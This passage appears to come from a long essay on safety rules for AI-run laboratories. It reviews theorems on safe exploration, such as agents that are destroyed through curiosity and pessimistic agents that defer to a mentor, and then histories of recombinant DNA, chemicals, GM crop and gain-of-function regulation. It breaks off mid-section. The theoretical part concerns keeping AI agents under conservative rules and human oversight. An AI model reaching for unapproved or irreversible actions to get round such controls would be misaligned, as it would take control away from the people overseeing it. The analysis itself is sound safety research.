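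The measure of similarity may be at fault. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) argues that whether a pair counts as a cliff depends partly on how the chemist measures distance between molecules. A better measure might put fluoroacetic acid far from acetic acid. But that measure is easy to design once somebody knows about the poison, and a safety proof needs the right distance before anyone has tested the new molecule. A laboratory could instead assume a slope steep enough to cover every known cliff. But if a one-atom change can use up the whole safety margin, the certified-safe set will contain only molecules that people have already tested.

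The dose of a single drug can be adjusted gradually. Doctors in Phase 1 trials start low and raise it in steps, which resembles SafeOpt. Small steps cannot protect volunteers if the first dose is unsafe. In 2006, six volunteers in London took a first dose of an antibody called TGN1412 that was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, and all six suffered organ failure.

### The agent that tries everything

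SafeOpt treats each experiment as separate, so a bad result doesn't prevent the next one. But some accidents end the experiments altogether. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that has one continuous history with no restarts. At each step, the agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

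They asked what happens to an agent that is certain to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" here means that the agent's prospects eventually get arbitrarily close to the best available from whatever situation it is in by then. This standard is forgiving because an agent trapped at the bottom of a pit still meets it by doing as well as anyone could there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no way to secure near-perfect rewards for ever, which the paper calls the "No Heaven" assumption. It follows that every event either happens at some point or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the power to bring about its destruction. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly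 always find a way to destroy itself.

The proof begins by showing that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff nine times and decides never to do so again. In some possible world that matches all its experience so far, the tenth jump would bring perfect rewards for ever. An agent that never makes that jump would fail to become optimal in that world, and it is supposed to become optimal in every possible world. So it has to jump again, and the same argument applies after any number of jumps.

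If each attempt carries a probability of disaster of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 per cent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1 per cent, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An agent with the theorem's guarantee would have to settle it.

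The theorem rules out guaranteeing both that a system will eventually find everything worth finding and that it will stay safe wherever there are traps. It sets no time by which disaster must occur, and it doesn't limit how much a system can find if it leaves some questions open. This is a weaker objection to safe science than it may sound, because nobody needs an AI chemist that becomes optimal in every conceivable universe. The paper notes that an agent which weighs the odds may at some point stop exploring because the likely gain no longer justifies the risk, and calls this reasonable.

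### The agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to leave such questions open. The agent holds many models of the world and gives each a probability. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, say 95 per cent, and then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. Bengio's proposed check averages the predicted harm over all theories, whereas this agent can reject a plan because just one of the selected models predicts a bad result.

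Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it has a mentor, possibly a human. The agent hands a decision to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do substantially better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking the mentor to decide.

"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" also proves that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. Conservative physical safety specifications have much the same purpose.

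The proof uses another imaginary world, a doom model that matches the true model except that all rewards are zero forever after the event happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the doom model. If β is high enough, it stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The imaginary world in the theorem about curiosity was instead a heaven, which forced the agent to jump because nobody could rule it out.

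This assumes that the true model and the mentor's true policy are among those the agent considers, and that real rewards are never zero. It also assumes that the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, as "a substance not on this inventory has left the building" surely is.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic, because the chance that it causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the doom model's initial probability. If the doom model starts at one in a million, limiting that chance to 1 per cent requires a β of 99.999999 per cent. The agent must then consider nearly every theory it gives any weight, however odd. Nobody can compute this for a realistic set of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal to approximate.

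A larger problem for science is that the result covers good events as well as bad ones. The first cure of a disease is unprecedented, and so is the first dose of a new antibiotic. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every simple unprecedented event in effect imposes a no-novel-release rule on itself, so anything new depends on the mentor.

Such a system can still improve on the mentor at familiar tasks. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, though one action yields twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to favour the better one. A factory running known processes probably contains many similar choices that people make out of habit.

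### Asking for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) combined the mentor with the idea of similar situations in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They start from what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward for ever, another leads to low reward for ever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result unless the agent can ask a mentor who knows the answer.

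Their agent asks for help when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor has already recommended the action it is considering. Otherwise it mostly acts alone. This method also depends on a slope limit, because they assume that advice which is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They proved that, under this and some standard assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and it needs help in a shrinking share of cases, even when some mistakes are permanent. They believe this may be the first formal proof of its kind for an unlimited range of situations.

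How quickly the agent becomes independent depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With n numbers, the proven upper limit on requests for help over T decisions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million decisions is about 32,000 requests with one number, 530,000 with 10 and 930,000 with 100. A real system might need far fewer. But these limits suggest why an AI could learn to run a reactor with a few dials fairly independently, while one that invents molecules might have to keep asking for help.

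The paper also considers sudden jumps in risk, such as a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres. It answers that a good description of the situation would treat 3 and 3.1 millimetres as far apart. The agent doesn't need the whole description, only a reliable way to tell when something is unfamiliar, but that is still hard for a new molecule. The mentor must also know the safe choice, and nobody knows the safe choice for an untested drug.

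### Wildavsky and trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related argument against safety rules decades earlier. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he denied that the accident refuted his view that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. He developed the case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that people find out what is safe mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He wrote that a rule of "trial without error", which permits a trial only after somebody has shown that it will produce no error, prevents harm from new things but also prevents people from discovering safer ones.

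The safe setting at 3.5 on the reactor's dial is an example. A rule that keeps the laboratory below 1.5 protects it from the gap, but also keeps its reactor permanently more dangerous than it needs to be. CEI's *Risks in the Modern World* recounts that Wildavsky used the example of jogging, which carries risks but tends to lower a person's risks overall. He also argued that strict limits make a society poorer, and so less able to pay for things like advanced medicine.

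Wildavsky's argument assumes that someone is left to learn from the mistake. Plaut and colleagues note that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. If an escaped organism killed most people, no one would be in a position to use the lesson. Morone and Woodhouse likewise single out environmental threats that could irreversibly damage the global ecosystem. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought that learning to recover from errors was usually the better strategy.

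The irreversibility argument is decisive for the escaped organism, but it shouldn't extend to every permanent harm. If a drug kills a volunteer, the harm to her is irreversible, but the doctors can still stop the trial and learn from it. Refusing a trial can also do irreversible harm, because a patient with lung fibrosis who dies waiting for a drug can't benefit when the rule changes. The argument therefore supports a ban on things that could spread beyond anyone's control much more strongly than a ban on all novelty, though it is difficult to tell beforehand which things could spread that way.

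### Making errors behind the wall

In the two-reactor example, the laboratory couldn't try setting 3.5 because it had no information from the far side of the gap and a burst vessel was unacceptable. Under the theory, it could cross the gap if either of those facts changed.

A burst is acceptable if it happens in a sealed test. If the laboratory builds a small copy of the reactor inside an armoured chamber, it can turn the dial straight to 3.5. If it measures a margin of 1.5 there, and the full-sized reactor behaves identically, every setting from 2.75 to 4.25 joins the certified-safe set. To use those settings, the operators must be able to start the full-sized reactor at 3.5 without sweeping the dial through the dangerous settings. This allows Wildavsky's trial and error inside the chamber while a default-deny rule applies outside it.

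The copy won't behave exactly like the full-sized reactor, so the laboratory must allow for the difference. If the full-sized reactor's margin could be up to 0.5 lower than the copy's, only the settings from 3 to 4 qualify. If it could be more than 1.5 lower, the laboratory can't certify any setting from the sealed test.

Simulation can provide information about safe regions that unsafe conditions separate from the known one. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) tested learners that already had data from a related task, and they reached separate safe regions that the ordinary methods couldn't. A simulation can serve as the related task, and it can also help engineers estimate how sharply safety may change as the experimental settings change. Its results are only reliable to the extent that it resembles the real system, so the same allowance for error applies.

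*GoSafe* (2021) offers a third approach, for machines that can recover. A robot tries settings that no one has certified, but it interrupts the trial and switches to a backup controller while the backup can still prevent a failure. This suits a robot arm, which a controller can stop mid-swing, but not a drug trial in which a patient swallows a pill and can't undo the dose.

Work on automated laboratories in 2026 has mostly dealt with hazards that engineers already understand. *Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out an architecture in which robots work within declared operating limits and a mathematical check keeps them from crossing into unsafe states. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that rehearses each run in a digital copy of the laboratory and rejects it if a container would overflow, a robot arm would hit something or two reagents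 could react dangerously. But a table of incompatible reagents has no entry for a compound that nobody has made, and under a default-deny rule the robot must stop when an entry is missing. Liu and colleagues point out that the software in the dye experiment didn't check for chemical hazards.

A sealed test can therefore certify more when it closely resembles the use outside. A battery cell tested in a closed chamber is the same object that will later go into a car, so the allowance for error can be small, and the sealed laboratories that already test electrolytes could greatly enlarge the certified-safe set. A mouse is a poorer model of a patient, and even tests in monkeys did not reveal the harm that TGN1412 later did to human volunteers. Some harms are also too rare for sealed tests to find reliably. If a drug injures one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about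 a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case.

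## What happened when human science was put under such rules?

The three laboratory rules have rough counterparts in the history of human research. Biologists worked behind containment barriers in the 1970s. European chemical companies faced a penalty for novelty for a quarter of a century, and European plant breeders have needed permission to grow genetically modified plants in fields since the early 1990s. Since May 2025, the United States has partially banned research that could make germs more dangerous. These cases give some idea of how much useful work remains possible under such rules, and of how the rules change as people learn more.

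### Bacteria behind two barriers

In June 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, found that an enzyme leaves "sticky ends" when it cuts DNA, which let her join pieces from different organisms. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, recounts how her plans frightened other scientists. The usual host for such recombinant DNA was the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. If a fragment carried a toxin gene or a hidden tumour virus, the bacteria might spread it, and nobody could tell in advance which fragments were dangerous. Researchers agreed to pause some experiments. In February 1975 more than 150 people met at the Asilomar resort in California to decide how to resume them.

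The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied only to laboratories it ran or funded. The NIH (1976) expected others to adopt them too, but a private company could legally ignore them.

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, which according to the National Library of Medicine ranged from P1, a laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, one designed for work with harmful or epidemic germs. Biological containment meant using a host too weak to live outside the laboratory. At its second level, no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. One approved strain needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, and bile killed it. If somebody poured a million such cells down a drain, the expected number of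 survivors would be 0.01, provided the strain was as weak as the tests suggested.

The required level depended mainly on the source of the DNA. DNA from humans and other primates needed the strictest conditions, because a virus hidden in it would be more likely to infect people. Nobody had to predict what each gene would do, so these guidelines were close to a conservative physical safety specification. They also prohibited releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment, and growing more than 10 litres of one without special permission.

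### The race to make human insulin

People with diabetes at that time injected insulin from pigs and cattle. In *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995), the economist Scott Stern describes how three groups tried to make human insulin in bacteria. One was Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard. Another was a partnership between the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, a new company founded by Herbert Boyer, also of UCSF, and the venture capitalist Bob Swanson.

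The university groups copied the natural insulin gene. They took messenger RNA, a cell's working copy of its genes, from tissue that produced insulin, turned it back into DNA and put the DNA into bacteria. For rat tissue, they needed a laboratory with contained air, a change of clothes and closely monitored waste. For human tissue, they needed a P4 laboratory, and most of those that qualified were military germ-warfare facilities.

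Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles to build the gene from laboratory chemicals. The guidelines didn't cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so the company could do this work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. Treating synthetic DNA differently had some justification, though it looks like a loophole because the bacteria would make the same protein either way. A chemist who assembles a gene piece by piece knows that it contains no hidden virus, unlike somebody who extracts it from a tumour.

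The rules delayed the UCSF group slightly. In January 1977 it tried to put the rat gene into bacteria using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes into a cell. NIH's advisory committee had approved this plasmid but hadn't yet certified it. When Rutter learned of the violation, the group stopped. About two months later NIH certified a different plasmid, and the group repeated the experiment successfully. The group didn't formally report the violation, which *Science* revealed about six months after publishing the results.

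Harvard had more trouble. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that Gilbert's group borrowed a P3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a year because Harvard's own was unfinished. By the summer of 1978 the group had bacteria that made and secreted rat insulin. Four members flew to England for a month to try the human gene in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert remembers arriving with "a laboratory in a kit", showering on the way in and out, and having gas masks ready in case the alarm went off.

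The team mistook rat DNA for the human gene and discovered the error back home. Earlier experiments had left the rat DNA on the team's own glass plates, as Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, reported that the scientists planned to try again in England in January, with clean glassware. Alex Ullrich of the UCSF group had gone to France, where the drug company Eli Lilly had a suitable facility and the rules were slightly looser. His samples became contaminated on the journey.

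By then Genentech had won. On 24 August 1978 its team at City of Hope got bacteria to make human insulin.

Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* says Harvard's researchers were hampered by more extensive legal restrictions than Genentech's researchers faced. The restrictions certainly hurt, because Harvard's group had only a month in a borrowed laboratory and no time to start again. But rat DNA on a glass plate would have ruined the experiment anywhere, and Stern thinks success at Porton Down might at best have let Harvard catch up with Genentech. He gives more weight to Genentech's focus. Gilbert also had students to train, and copying natural genes taught researchers more about how genes work. Genentech only wanted a product, and it had already practised on a smaller human hormone in 1977.

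The rules probably affected who made human insulin first and by which method, but they didn't stop it from being made. Genentech succeeded 26 months after NIH issued the guidelines. Lilly scaled up the process, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982, helped by long experience with pig and cattle insulin. Human insulin also suits a no-novel-release rule unusually well, because the modified bacteria stay in a steel tank and the molecule that leaves is one that healthy people already make. A strict rule would still have had to cover any traces of bacterial protein in the vials.

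The losses are harder to identify. Researchers who wanted to study natural human genes, rather than make a known protein, could not substitute synthetic ones. According to Stern, they did not isolate and sequence the natural human insulin gene until late 1979, after NIH had relaxed its guidelines. Technical difficulty may account for much of that delay.

### Why the guidelines loosened so quickly

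NIH finished the first big revision of its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978. In January 1980, it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The Congressional Research Service (1982) estimated that about 80 per cent of all studies used that strain. Most of the field had therefore worked under the strictest rules for about three and a half years.

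Several findings had made the early fears look exaggerated. K-12 turned out to be bad at settling in the human gut, even when it hadn't been deliberately weakened. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes usually contain stretches that bacteria can't edit out, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of human DNA would seldom make a working human protein from it. Laboratories had also run many experiments without any known illness from recombinant DNA.

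The most direct evidence came from an experiment that the rule made possible. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They worked in a P4 laboratory in case the experiment proved dangerous. The mice almost never caught the virus, and the DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. As with the small reactor in its armoured chamber, the results of a contained test helped to change the rule for work outside containment.

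It also helped that NIH had issued guidelines rather than a law, because its director could change them after the advisory committee had discussed a proposal in public. The committee's members understood the experiments, and from the end of 1978 it also included more non-biologists. Paul Berg, who helped to organise Asilomar and ran the laboratory where Mertz worked, later doubted that the approach could work again. Asimov quotes his explanation that the scientists of 1975 settled the matter before opposition hardened, whereas newer technologies often involve commercial interests and deep conflicts over values.

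The guidelines are only now due for replacement. In August the NIH (2026) published a draft policy that would cover all biological hazards rather than only altered DNA, and would remove paperwork for low-risk research.

The ban on deliberate release took longer to lift in practice. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in 1982 to spray potatoes with bacteria missing a gene for a protein that helps frost form. Lawsuits and reviews delayed the first authorised trials until 1987, although similar bacteria without that gene already exist in nature.

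### A list of 100,106 chemicals

European chemicals law had something close to a no-novel-release rule for 25 years, except that companies could sell new substances if they supplied test results. Officials compiled an inventory of the 100,106 substances that companies reported as being on the market by September 1981. Anyone could go on selling a listed substance without new tests. The maker of an unlisted, or "new", substance had to test it and notify the authorities, in later years from sales of only 10 kilograms a year.

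With this inventory, an inspector could look up whether a substance counted as already in use. But the list stayed closed to new entries, so a chemical that came on the market in 1985 and proved harmless for 20 years was still officially new in 2005.

The cost of testing fell most heavily on substances sold in small volumes. If the required tests cost €50,000, that would come to 5 cents per kilogram over 1,000 tonnes, but €500 per kilogram over the 100 kilograms that a company might sell to its first few customers. The company had to pay before it knew whether anybody would want more. It could avoid the expense by choosing a substance from the old list, even if a new one was likely to be safer.

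By the mid-2000s companies had notified about 3,800 new substances, or roughly 150 a year. In a 2001 white paper, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, concluded that the law had discouraged research and innovation and left European industry behind its American and Japanese competitors in developing new substances. The old chemicals still made up more than 99 per cent of the volume on the market, and officials had singled out only about 140 of them for full assessment.

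The Commission had a reason to be harsh, because it was arguing for a new law. Counts of new chemicals also exaggerate the gap between countries. In the United States, companies notify the government before they make a new chemical and need not run a standard set of tests first, so the American count includes many substances that never reached the market. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because companies will favor a product that doesn't need expensive tests over a similar one that does.

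The law that replaced this system, known as REACH, came into force in June 2007. It removed the penalty on new substances by easing the requirements for them and requiring safety data for old substances as well. A company making or importing less than a tonne of a substance a year no longer had to register it, which raised the threshold for new substances a hundredfold, and a substance used only for product research could get a five-year exemption. Makers of old substances had until 2018 to register the last of them, by which time companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

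The reform spread the verification burden over old and new substances according to how much of each people used, without reducing the total. The amount used is a better guide to exposure than the year a chemical first went on sale. Some companies complained that they had to move research staff to registration work. But a manufacturer choosing between an old solvent and a new one no longer had a legal reason to prefer the untested old one. A rule that treats everything already in use as acceptable would give an AI laboratory the same reason to prefer untested old substances.

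### Modified crops on two continents

With crops, the disputed step is releasing them outdoors. Farmers can't grow wheat in sealed buildings at a price anyone would pay, and breeders need to know how a plant behaves in real soil and weather.

The United States allowed breeders to field-test genetically modified plants under such rules on a large scale. Its Department of Agriculture approved four field releases in 1985 and 1,194 in 2002, and averaged around 800 a year over the following decade. From 1993, breeders working with most familiar crops only had to notify the department and meet set conditions, such as keeping the plot away from related plants. By September 2013 the department had freed 96 modified plants from its controls entirely.

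In the EU, each release needed its own consent from a national authority, and selling a modified crop needed approval at EU level. In 1998 member states stopped approving new modified crops, and didn't resume until 2004. A survey by the Commission's research centre found that applications for field trials fell by 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001. In the same survey, 39 per cent of the companies and institutes that replied had cancelled research on modified organisms. Many blamed the unclear legal situation or the lack of a market. By the late 2010s European researchers were applying for only about ten trials a year.

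The German company BASF first applied in 1996 to grow Amflora, a potato genetically modified to produce starch for paper and glue. It got permission in 2010 but gave up on the European market in 2012, and a court annulled the permission in 2013. European farmers now grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain. In the United States, modified varieties cover more than 90 per cent of the land planted with maize, soya and cotton.

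American rules weren't always quicker. Smart, Blum and Wesseler found that the regulatory process took an average of about 2,470 days in the United States and 1,760 in the EU. But the American figure includes years of field trials, while most of the European applications were to import crops that breeders had already tested elsewhere.

An industry survey put the average cost of bringing a modified crop trait to market at $115 million, and the average time at 16.5 years, for traits introduced between 2017 and 2022. Regulation accounted for more than a third of the cost, because a crop traded worldwide needs approval in many countries. Large seed companies funded the survey, but even half that sum would be too much for most universities and small breeders. A strict release rule can therefore determine who does the research as well as how much is done.

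The loss to farming is real but hard to measure. A review of 147 studies by Klümper and Qaim found that modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent on average and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent. Gains were largest in developing countries. European farmers, who have fewer insect pests and good access to other methods, would probably have gained less.

The EU rule also didn't keep modified crops out of Europe. The EU has approved dozens of them as food and animal feed. European farmers may not sow modified soya, but they feed it to their pigs, and they import tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly from countries that grow modified varieties.

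Supporters of strict rules can point to accidents. In 2006, traces of an unapproved genetically modified rice turned up in American long-grain rice, several years after field trials of that variety ended. Export markets closed, and the company responsible, Bayer, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but the case shows that a protocol specifying the distance between plots doesn't guarantee that a field trial is contained.

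### Plants that could have arisen anyway

Gene editing made the European rule harder to defend. Older methods usually insert a gene from another species, but editing can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by these newer methods fall under the law on modified organisms. A later European Commission study concluded that the law was not fit for regulating them.

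One problem was enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) notes that laboratories can't tell some edited plants from plants that acquired the same mutation naturally or through ordinary breeding. An inspector with a sample of flour from such a plant would have to rely on the paperwork, which removes much of the appeal of a rule about physical things.

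The new law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law treats them like ordinary plants once an authority has confirmed their status. The test for category 1 limits the size of each change, the number of changes in each protein-coding gene, and the total number in the plant. More complex plants go into category 2 and stay under the old rules. Regulators can apply the test by counting, without modelling what each change does to the plant or to the insects that feed on it. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example of what editing can produce.

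The count works because breeders have already released many plants with changes of this size. But a small change isn't necessarily harmless, since changing one DNA letter can be enough to alter a protein. The law also keeps some plants out of category 1 however small the change. It excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkiller, because farmers might spray more and weeds might become resistant. It also excludes plants edited to produce a known insecticide, because the insecticide might kill pollinators.

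The European Commission says the new law will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling and 27 years after the EU adopted the law the court was interpreting. Until then, the old rules cover every edited plant. The United States exempted many edited plants in 2020, but in December 2024 a federal court threw out the regulation that contained the exemption.

### The pause on dangerous gain-of-function research

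Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, for example by making a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. It can show which mutations health officials should watch for. But if the altered germ escaped, it could cause the pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

A May 2025 executive order suspended US federal funding for research of this kind that officials considered dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that no overarching federal law set enforceable penalties for poor laboratory safety, and that federal policy generally did not cover privately funded work. The order called for detailed rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any.

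The rules finally came in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are that a germ becomes

- more harmful,
- better at defeating immunity or vaccines,
- resistant to treatment or harder to detect,
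- more stable or more easily spread,
- able to infect new hosts or tissues,
- more dangerous because its hosts have become more susceptible,
- or present again after it had died out.

Projects that might qualify go to a new independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves countries or organisations on a list of concern. The policy applies as soon as somebody plans to make one of these agents.

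*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some antibody research with no direct link to germs also stopped.

The hospital group that wanted a new antibiotic could run into the same difficulty. Before testing an antibiotic in people, developers normally expose bacteria to it to see how quickly resistance appears. This experiment is meant to produce resistant bacteria, one of the seven outcomes. The ban would then cover it if the resistant germ could seriously harm society, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether tuberculosis meets that condition. An experiment on a harmless laboratory strain should pass, but its results are less useful.

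Much of the criticism concerns this vagueness. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such research, said in remarks relayed by Huxiu that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safe facilities and training. Specialists interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worried that the country would be less prepared for future outbreaks.

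Supporters argue that the benefits never justified the danger. When the president signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that this research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and might accidentally cause one. He wanted the public to be able to refuse the risk. In its July announcement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH welcomed the first explicit ban on work that could endanger American lives.

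The return of an influenza strain in 1977 gives this argument some force. The strain was almost identical to one from around 1950. Influenza viruses normally change a great deal in that time, so it had probably been stored in a freezer and escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world. Containment worked well for the feeble bacteria of the 1970s, but no researcher can be sure that it will work every time, and a single failure could let a dangerous organism spread.

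The policy is broad, but it lacks the clarity that is the main advantage of a crude rule such as "grow nothing outside P4". It replaces a list of named germs with a judgement about risk, which each scientist must certify under threat of penalties. A cautious university will therefore give up some experiments that the policy allows.

The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to tell institutions how to comply, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies' guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the projects NIH has identified stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Even if reviewers cleared it immediately after the November deadline, a project that stopped in July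 2025 would have lost 16 months.

### Giving up mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* proposed a much narrower ban, on creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Cells build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains only right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Viruses that kill bacteria, and much of the human immune system, recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not detect it. The scientists feared it could infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

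They asked researchers not to create such organisms, and funders not to pay for them, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue. These molecules can't reproduce, and mirror-image protein fragments could make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

This ban seems to require little sacrifice, for several reasons. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. No patient or company depends on one. Its most obvious use would be to make mirror molecules, and chemists can already make many of those without it. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells, so they were giving up their own projects.

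The restrictions could still come to hinder more useful research. Chemists find it hard to make large mirror proteins, and a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins, would help. It would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell, and researchers disagree about whether to stop before or after building one. Huxiu reports that some scientists consider a ban on mirror life premature. The U.S. Government nevertheless won't fund the creation of mirror organisms, though that doesn't bind a company spending its own money.

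The proposal is easier to apply than the wider gain-of-function policy, because chemists can measure which way a molecule turns polarised light, and a drug molecule plainly isn't an organism. It also targets things that could spread beyond anyone's control, where learning by trial and error makes the least sense. A sealed AI laboratory bound only by this rule could still ship every drug, battery and catalyst discussed so far.

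### Accidents that nobody can count

These histories can't show how safe the rules made anyone. If 300 laboratories work for ten years without an accident, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one accident per 1,000 laboratory-years. That limit is reassuring if an accident means a sick technician, but not if it could start a pandemic. And if the laboratories followed strict rules throughout, nobody can tell from their record what would have happened without the rules.

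How much the rules held back science is almost as hard to measure, because none of the cases had a proper control group. The closest is the comparison between crops in Europe and the United States, but European shoppers and supermarkets were also more hostile to modified food, and breeders might have cancelled many trials even under American law. European chemical companies had different customers and energy prices from American ones. In the insulin race, a dirty glass plate may have affected the outcome more than the guidelines did.

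Hindsight can also mislead. The early caution looks wasteful now because recombinant bacteria turned out to be much safer than people feared in 1975, but it would look wise if Martin and Rowe's mice had fallen ill. The researchers who agreed to the pause couldn't have known how dangerous the bacteria were, and they lost a few years finding out.

If an AI system did ten years of human research in one, the work lost during a pause as long as the strict phase of the DNA guidelines would equal 35 years of research at the human pace. The system could also design and analyse the experiments that justify relaxing a rule much sooner, but mice in those experiments would still take as long to fall ill. Committees and parliaments might not speed up at all. The EU took almost eight years after its court's ruling to agree on a law for gene-edited plants, although a Commission study had found the old law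 unfit within the first three years.

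## Do approved exceptions solve the problem or only move it?

European plant breeders could apply for consent to a field trial, and American biologists in the 1970s could ask NIH for special permission to grow more than 10 litres of altered bacteria. An AI laboratory could have a similar exception route, with someone lifting the no-novel-release rule for the few new things worth releasing. But that person would have to know which new things are worth releasing.

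### From the laboratory to the ward

For the new antibiotic, a complete exception route would have six steps.

1. The laboratory's operators submit a proposal naming the molecule, the amount they want to release, who will receive it and why.
2. Robots gather evidence behind the barriers by testing the molecule on bacteria, human cells and animals.
3. Reviewers with no stake in the product read the evidence. They can refuse, ask for more tests or approve with conditions.
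4. Doctors give small doses to a few dozen volunteers.
5. The doctors monitor the volunteers and stop if they see any of the warning signs that everyone agreed on beforehand.
6. If the volunteers stay well, the reviewers can approve a larger release, with more monitoring. If not, the doctors stop the trial and the operators recall the remaining tablets.

The rule stays easy to enforce because an approval only adds a line to the inventory, giving the molecule, the maximum number of grams and the hospital it can go to. The guard at the door still doesn't need to understand pharmacology, though the reviewers in step 3 now need to know a great deal about it.

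### When the reviewers run out of time

Working exception routes differ most in what happens when reviewers haven't decided by the deadline.

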